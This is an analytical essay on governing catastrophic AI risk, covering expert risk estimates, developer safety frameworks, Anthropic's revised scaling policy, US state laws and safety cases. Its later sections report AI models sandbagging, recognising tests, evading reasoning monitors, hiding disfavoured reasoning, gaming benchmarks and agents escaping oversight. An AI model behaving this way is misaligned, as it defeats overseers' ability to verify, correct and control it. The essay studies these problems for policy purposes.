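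Individual experts differ far more than the medians suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. He also found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent people might not control. Estimates from the 241 language models vary much less, with 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

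None of these numbers measures the risk, and comparing them with the nuclear limits gives only a rough sense of scale. The researchers' 5%, spread evenly over 75 years, comes to about 1 in 1,500 a year. The NRC's benchmark for a large release, applied to all of the roughly 94 American reactors, comes to about 1 in 10,600 a year. NRC staff once proposed defining a large release as one that could kill a single person off site. The AI figure is about seven times as high, and the harm could include everybody. The researchers may be badly wrong, but a developer that wants the public to tolerate the risk needs evidence that they are.

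### The case for accepting a large risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a high risk could be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

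His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly chance of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately with a probability of disaster *x* raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would fall to one in three.

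The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. Waiting is worthwhile when it reduces the danger faster than people die of other causes. Launching immediately is usually best if the initial risk is low. Higher risk justifies a delay, typically of less than ten years unless the danger is very great and safety research is slow. The best delay is shorter when safety research advances very quickly, because the danger soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

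A cruder count of lives illustrates the argument for some delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the world's population, even if superintelligence could have prevented all of them. A year's delay would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone can accept Bostrom's concern for the dying and still support several years of delay, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

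*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of existing people. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best overall timing. Including future generations could change the answer greatly, since extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few years would prevent few of them. People alive now also care about more than their own lifespan. One commenter on the paper mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he is among the people whose lives superintelligence might extend in Bostrom's model, but he fears that the race to build it will kill him before he is 65.

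*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a more cautious figure, with the surprising result that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles. That is a reason not to leave the decision to the people running the companies, even if they would share the danger.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

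The surgery comparison omits something that any hospital would insist on, the patient's consent. The argument that developers need the public's consent has three premises:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious chance of death or permanent loss of control over their future.
2. Nobody may impose so grave a risk on other people without their consent, even for a good purpose.
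3. The public has not consented.

If all three are true, developers may not go ahead until the public agrees.

The best objection to the first premise is that stopping development also exposes people to death. A 75-year-old with cancer might accept a 10% risk of universal death for a chance at a cure, and a ban would take that chance away. But a drug company cannot give an untested drug to unwilling patients just because the disease kills people every day. In medical ethics, harming someone is different from failing to rescue them, and the patient's choice matters even when the doctor has weighed the risks correctly. The danger described in the premise remains, but the objection does mean that advocates of a long delay owe an explanation to the people who would die waiting.

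Defenders of development can answer the demand for consent by pointing out that nobody held a vote on cars, electricity or the internet. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large plant. If every exposed person had a veto, almost no technology would be lawful. This argument defeats a general rule that all risks need individual consent, but it is less persuasive for extinction. The harm from cars and coal was limited, and later generations could reduce it with seat belts, filters or different fuels. A narrower rule that requires consent only for grave and irreversible risks is still defensible.

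The strongest reply to the claim that the public hasn't consented is that its elected representatives can decide for it. Americans don't vote on each new nuclear reactor, but they elect Congress, which created a regulator and told it to protect the public adequately. Congress also has the power to restrict AI developers, and an elected president has signed the Accord with six of them. But Congress has never decided what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and a failure to legislate can reflect deadlock as easily as approval. The Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't bind developers to a limit either. American institutions also represent only about 4% of the people exposed. Other governments can protest or negotiate, but their citizens can't vote in American elections.

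Unanimous consent is impossible, so the argument can't justify giving every person on Earth a veto. It does support the weaker conclusion that a publicly accountable body, rather than the developer, should set the limit on catastrophic risk before anyone takes that risk. Nuclear power comes much closer than AI to meeting that condition. Its regulator published goals, heard objections and worked under a law passed by Congress. Frontier AI developers in the United States still decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

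### What opinion polls can settle

Polls show that Americans are cautious about AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally.

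In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked more than 1,500 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The split was more even, with 44% expecting more harm and 38% more good. The questions are different, and someone can expect a chatbot to be useful at work while wanting strict rules for the company that makes it.

Estimates of AI risk can depend as much on who is asked as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, the two surveys were more than two years apart, and people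 who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. A nationally representative poll avoids the last problem, but its answers still depend on the wording.

The Gallup result is good evidence against the claim that Americans want speed at the expense of safety rules. It can't show what risk they would accept, because the question didn't specify the probability of disaster, the length of any delay or the benefits they would give up. A poll could include those figures, but people would be reacting to numbers that experts dispute. Answering a poll also isn't the same as consenting, since respondents haven't heard the evidence argued and their answers aren't binding. Polls can show Congress that voters want a limit, but Congress or a regulator would still have to choose one and defend it.

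## Safety standards: what developers must do and who writes the rules

A limit on catastrophic risk has no effect until someone turns it into safety standards that engineers can follow and outsiders can check. These standards take three forms. A process standard requires specific steps, such as testing every new model for skill in virology before release. A performance standard sets the result but leaves the method open, for example by requiring that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to trick a model into helping with a weapon succeed. A disclosure duty requires only that the developer write and publish its own safety policy.

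A developer can run every test that a process standard lists and still release a dangerous model, because the list may omit the test that would have revealed the danger. A performance standard, which sets a required result, avoids that problem only if the result can be measured, and nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will contribute to an epidemic. A disclosure duty is easy to enforce but may achieve little, because a company can comply in full with a policy that says only "we will test our models when we think it appropriate." American law on frontier models relies heavily on disclosure, so its effect depends greatly on what companies choose to write in their policies.

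### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind came soon after. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many more companies promised to write one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that twelve companies had done so, but six others that had promised to, including Mistral, had not.

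The usual framework has four steps:

1. The developer names a danger, such as a biological weapon, and works out how a model could contribute to it.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would make the danger much worse.
3. It tests each new model against the threshold. The testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, since a determined criminal would do the same.
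4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the matching safeguards, typically filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

Under a complete framework, the developer should also stop training or hold back the model if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic calls these arrangements "if-then" commitments. They are appealing because a company can agree to costly precautions before it needs them, while the costs are still hypothetical.

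Testing has proved harder than the early frameworks assumed. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a virology quiz doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company applied its stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but it had only weak evidence to persuade other companies or governments that a dangerous ability had arrived.

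### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. These thresholds come from the version that took effect on 8 July, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

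At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. Separate programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, though vetted users such as researchers can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights more closely. At the higher threshold, it plans to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

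The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. According to OpenAI, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. OpenAI aims to make the model hard to trick, watch for harmful use and reserve some abilities for trusted users. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework lists specific measures only as "potential safeguards" and doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them.

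For most dangers, Google DeepMind sets one threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Stelling and colleagues criticise the company for tying these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", and for saying only that its response "may include" the safeguards it lists. The company does better on theft, where it matches thresholds to security levels developed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and explains why the theft of a particular kind of model would be dangerous.

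The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold matters because it stays fixed as new models are released. Suppose a rival's model is already dangerous and a new model helps a novice only slightly more. If the baseline were today's tools, the new model would add little risk, so its developer could release it without safeguards, and the next developer could make the same argument. Compared with the tools of 2021, both models are dangerous. Anthropic's higher threshold also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the answer depends on what others have already released.

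Companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattack. It rated earlier models no higher than High, but has since announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic had never made cyberattack a formal category, and in February 2026 it removed the remaining references to it, along with those to nuclear and radiological weapons, without giving a reason. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out AI that acts autonomously because it considers the studies of that risk immature. Each choice might be defensible, but a company that chooses its own list of dangers can follow its framework faithfully and still be unprepared for a danger it left out.

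### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The hardest promise for a developer to keep in any safety framework is the promise to stop. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it published a complete rewrite without that commitment. Firstpost quoted the company as saying it would "no longer abide by" the promise to pause when a model's abilities outran its safeguards.

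The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights from government-backed thieves, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a very powerful model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it has matched their safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race where some companies are less cautious than others. A revision in April added that Anthropic may also pause in any other circumstances.

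Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous its models are, including some that it uses only internally, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. In February, for instance, it set a goal of finding ways past its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

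Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on every developer, not just one. Suppose, for example, three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 5.9%. If the most careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 4%. But if its absence makes the other two less careful and raises their risk to 3% each, the total returns to about 5.9%. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that the paused company would lose its good influence on the others. Anthropic has given reasons to believe this but has not measured it.

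Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy. Federal policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the ambiguous test results gave only weak support for collective action. Some safeguards that the old policy implied for future models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

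Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers still believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, argue that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because it would have cost the company money. They think a report published alongside the model, admitting that the risk is unacceptable, would not get the same reaction. They also fear that companies which copied the original policy will now weaken their own commitments without adopting the Risk Reports.

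The old promise was weaker than its admirers thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say many people still took the promise as binding and Anthropic didn't correct them. The two doubted that the company would ever have paused. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they came to view it more favourably because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and because no other developer explains its decisions so systematically.

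Their defence is reasonable on honesty but less convincing on safety, because a promise can be useful even if the company might break it. Breaking it publicly, with a dangerous model ready for release, would have been embarrassing, and safety staff can use the fear of that embarrassment when they argue with the sales department. Williams and Freund also observe that if only collective action can make AI safe, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be pressing hard for regulation. In their judgement, its efforts by March fell short of that. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

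The rewritten policy got an early test in November. One of its thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, and Anthropic treats it as crossed if AI's contribution has probably doubled the pace of progress, so that two normal years of progress happen in one. If the effective computing power behind the best models grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic concluded on 9 November, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet this threshold, but told investors the next day that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, had already found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had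 crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low at the time.

Under the new policy, if the threshold is met, Anthropic commits to monitor its own AI development more closely, do more alignment testing and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It commits to pause only if one of the two promises about competitors applies. Anthropic did suspend the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it did so voluntarily and could choose to resume.

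### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve published frameworks with how companies in aviation, nuclear power and finance are expected to manage serious risks. They drew up 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. A definite "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, and others reviewed the resulting 780 scores.

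| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

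Even the top-scoring companies had large gaps. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk, and it got full marks for specifying how often it would test its models. But it set no security or misuse standards for models beyond its ASL-3 level. OpenAI gave the best description of the twelve of how to bring out a model's full abilities, but it never stated how much security would be enough to protect a dangerous model's weights. Among the lowest scorers, Cohere got zero for its plans to test models against thresholds, although it explained better than any other company how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity. xAI got zero for security because it claimed only "appropriate" standards. Its draft had included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for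 cyberattack.

No company stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept, though a few specified how much harm they meant. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without a probability, neither figure is a risk limit as the FAA or the NRC would understand the term. No company set a measurable target for its filters, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed, or committed to a process for finding dangers that nobody had listed.

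The researchers scored documents, so a careless company that promises a lot will outscore a careful one that writes little. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether the company had set it at the right level. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The study covered Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so its first place is weak evidence about the current version. Other rankings differ; for example, the website AI Lab Watch, which counts research and other evidence of conduct, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

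Most of these objections don't apply to one result. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A developer can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it. Some parts of AI risk management may still depend on scientific progress, but companies can name a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without it, and most had documented neither.

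### What the state laws add

States have begun to turn the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California did so first with SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

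Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

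New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

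California's law therefore requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and keep the promises in them. The state doesn't decide which abilities are dangerous or which safeguards are enough. The law gives the public information it lacked, and a developer that breaks a promise now risks action by the attorney general as well as bad press. But the law also rewards vague promises. In the first year of its own safety policy, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline and admitted the delay. If that deadline had been part of a framework under SB 53, missing it might have been a violation. A rival that had promised only to test "as appropriate" could have skipped the tests without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Courts have not yet settled how much a phrase such as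 "as appropriate" commits a company to.

A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Even if the promise to pause had been in the statutory framework, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to remove it by publishing the change with a justification. The fines are also small for the largest companies. Anthropic's share sale raised more than 81,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

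### Who should write the standards?

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026 to demand more than this. They asked Congress to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluations and a federal minimum that would not override stricter state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

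They base their argument on the companies' record, citing that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight, the accounts of several whistleblowers, and developers' failure to be fully open about unreleased models. They argue that voluntary commitments bind companies only as far as the companies allow. The frameworks lend this some support, since the versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's that Stelling and colleagues examined both left the company room to judge its safeguards against what competitors were doing. If every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can set the standard for them all. A standard fixed by law would remove that excuse and protect a company that wants to be careful from losing customers to one that doesn't.

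The first argument against writing detailed standards into law is that they would soon be outdated. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin to leave before the next threshold. The company dropped both figures 13 months later because they had not worked well. In 2026 alone it revised its threshold for automated research in February, April and July. A legislature could not have kept up, and a company that had to follow an outdated rule would waste effort on the wrong tests. SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that dates from 2023, and computing power is an increasingly poor guide to ability, as Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

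Developers also know things that officials don't. They see models months before release, employ many of the people who understand them, and discover new kinds of misuse by watching millions of users. If officials wrote a list of required filters, it would probably be out of date. A federal agency can also come under political pressure to weaken its standards, and the weaker rules would then apply to every developer.

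These are good arguments against putting technical details in a statute, but they don't show that companies should decide how safe is safe enough. The FAA has kept its billion-hour limit for decades while aircraft and the methods for testing them have changed greatly, so a limit on results can outlast the techniques for meeting it. Developers' greater knowledge also doesn't give them the public's consent, and the company that knows the most about a model may have the most to gain from releasing it.

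Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign authority over who gets access to powerful models. Developers can change their own rules quickly, but nobody independent verifies them. Legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies systems against published criteria. Such a body would need technical staff, access to the models, and a law that makes its decisions binding.

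Anthropic writes in its own policy that its recommendations would probably be best carried out by a similar arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. For biological weapons, Congress could define the catastrophe to prevent and direct a regulator to set the acceptable risk. The regulator would publish the thresholds and update them as the science improved. Each developer would then choose its own filters and tests, which is the part of the job companies do best, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that these measures are good enough. The regulator could reject the safety case, and a company that failed to meet the standard could no longer respond by rewriting the standard.

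## Evidence that a model is safe enough, from training to release

A regulator who can reject a safety case and a developer deciding whether to release its next model both need a way to tell a good safety case from a bad one. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling it out.

### What a capability test can show

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that stands in for a real harm, such as breaking into a practice network or solving the laboratory problems a virologist would face. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

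Chance also limits what testers can conclude from a model's failures. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, they can be about 95% confident only that its true success rate is below 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup>), and a criminal who used it for 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row, and the result would still apply only to the instructions and tools they had used.

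As models improve, testers also run out of tests that are hard enough. A model that passes nearly everything is at least as good as the test requires, but its score doesn't show how much better it is. Harder tests are slow to build, and measuring how long a task takes a person may mean paying an expert to work on it for days. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

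### Models that recognise a test

If a model can recognise an alignment test, its behaviour in the test may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as drivers may slow down only when they see a police car. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document describing its tests of the model, reported in November 2026 that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

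METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's evidence of good alignment. XenoSpectrum (2026) reports a later dispute between Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute over the institute's tests. Both agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training, which would be reassuring, or from awareness of the test, which would make the result almost meaningless.

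Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned. Suppose also that a well-aligned model always passes the alignment test, and a misaligned one passes only if it recognises the test. If a misaligned model would recognise the test 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would do so 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. The developer therefore has to know how often its model recognises tests before it can interpret a pass, and a model does not always say when it suspects it is being tested.

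### A small safety case

A test result becomes useful once someone explains what it is supposed to prove. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The context matters because an argument that staff can safely use a model in a locked-down office does not cover releasing it to millions of people. Engineers in other dangerous industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that governments should encourage AI companies to produce them and should consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

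Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a model will not enable a novice to make a biological weapon in the following year. It might support this claim with three sub-claims. The percentages are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't guide a novice through the work | In a trial with a harmless organism, novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine | 30% |
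| Filters stop dangerous requests | Paid outsiders spent months trying to get past them and failed | 5% |
| Nobody will steal the weights and strip out the filters | Hired intruders could not reach the weights | 10% |

The main claim fails only if the model has the ability and at least one safeguard fails. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one safeguard fails is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Multiplying this by the 30% chance that the model has the ability gives about a 4.4% chance that the main claim fails. The chance of an attack is lower, since someone would still have to attempt one.

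The developer can also use the table to decide what to fix. Better filters, with a 1% chance of failure instead of 5%, would reduce the total to about 3.3%. Better protection of the weights, with a 2% chance of theft instead of 10%, would reduce it to about 2.1%. Theft therefore contributes more to the total than filter failure does, even though filters get more public attention. A safety case can also fail because it leaves something out. This one does not consider whether the model might cause harm on its own initiative.

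Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains an argument of this kind, with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It rates each of these as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

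Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they don't share a flaw. But if current models can hide misalignment from tests, earlier ones might have hidden it too, so alignment tests and experience with earlier models could mislead Anthropic in the same way. If severe misalignment does exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

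### Why the usual arguments weaken as models improve

Developers usually argue that a model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. All three arguments get harder to make as models become more capable.

Inability is the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to trust the model or the company's safeguards, but it no longer applies once the model gains the ability. In the invented case above, that would raise the chance that the argument is wrong from 4.4% to 14.5%, even with the same safeguards. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how a model that Anthropic kept for internal use made a large jump on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers.

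Safeguards last longer, but a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also better at finding them in the systems that contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Defences could then improve along with the threat, though this would help less if the defending model shared the blind spots or bad intentions of the model it was guarding against.

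Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail if developers reward the model for how its reasoning looks, because it may learn to leave out the parts they wouldn't like. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that its training had put this kind of pressure on models' reasoning quite often, and that in one case agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. A safety case that assumed constant monitoring would have been wrong on that occasion, however good the monitor was. OpenAI has since suggested that labs' first shared safety check should cover the ability to monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not say how a lab would pass it.

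Once a model is able to cause a catastrophe and might get past its safeguards, the case that it is safe depends on its good intentions, which are the hardest thing to prove. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged that most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because people can still check much of what today's models do, and a good record on that work is weak evidence about how models will behave when people can't check it.

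Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that developers are ready to write meaningful safety cases. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether its training taught it to game them. She also finds the companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the big open questions as scientists do than check off the parts of a structured argument.

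Her criticism of the evidence is convincing, but it doesn't make safety cases pointless. A developer that has to write "somewhat likely" beside a claim about preventing catastrophe at least shows outsiders which claim to scrutinise. The greater danger is that a calculation hides how the parts depend on one another. A single jump in ability could make a model able to cause the harm and, at the same time, better at defeating safeguards and recognising tests. Multiplying the separate chances of failure would then greatly understate the total risk.

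### METR's review of 20 October 2026

The best outside check on Anthropic's August argument about misalignment is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, did no testing of their own, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions.

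Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

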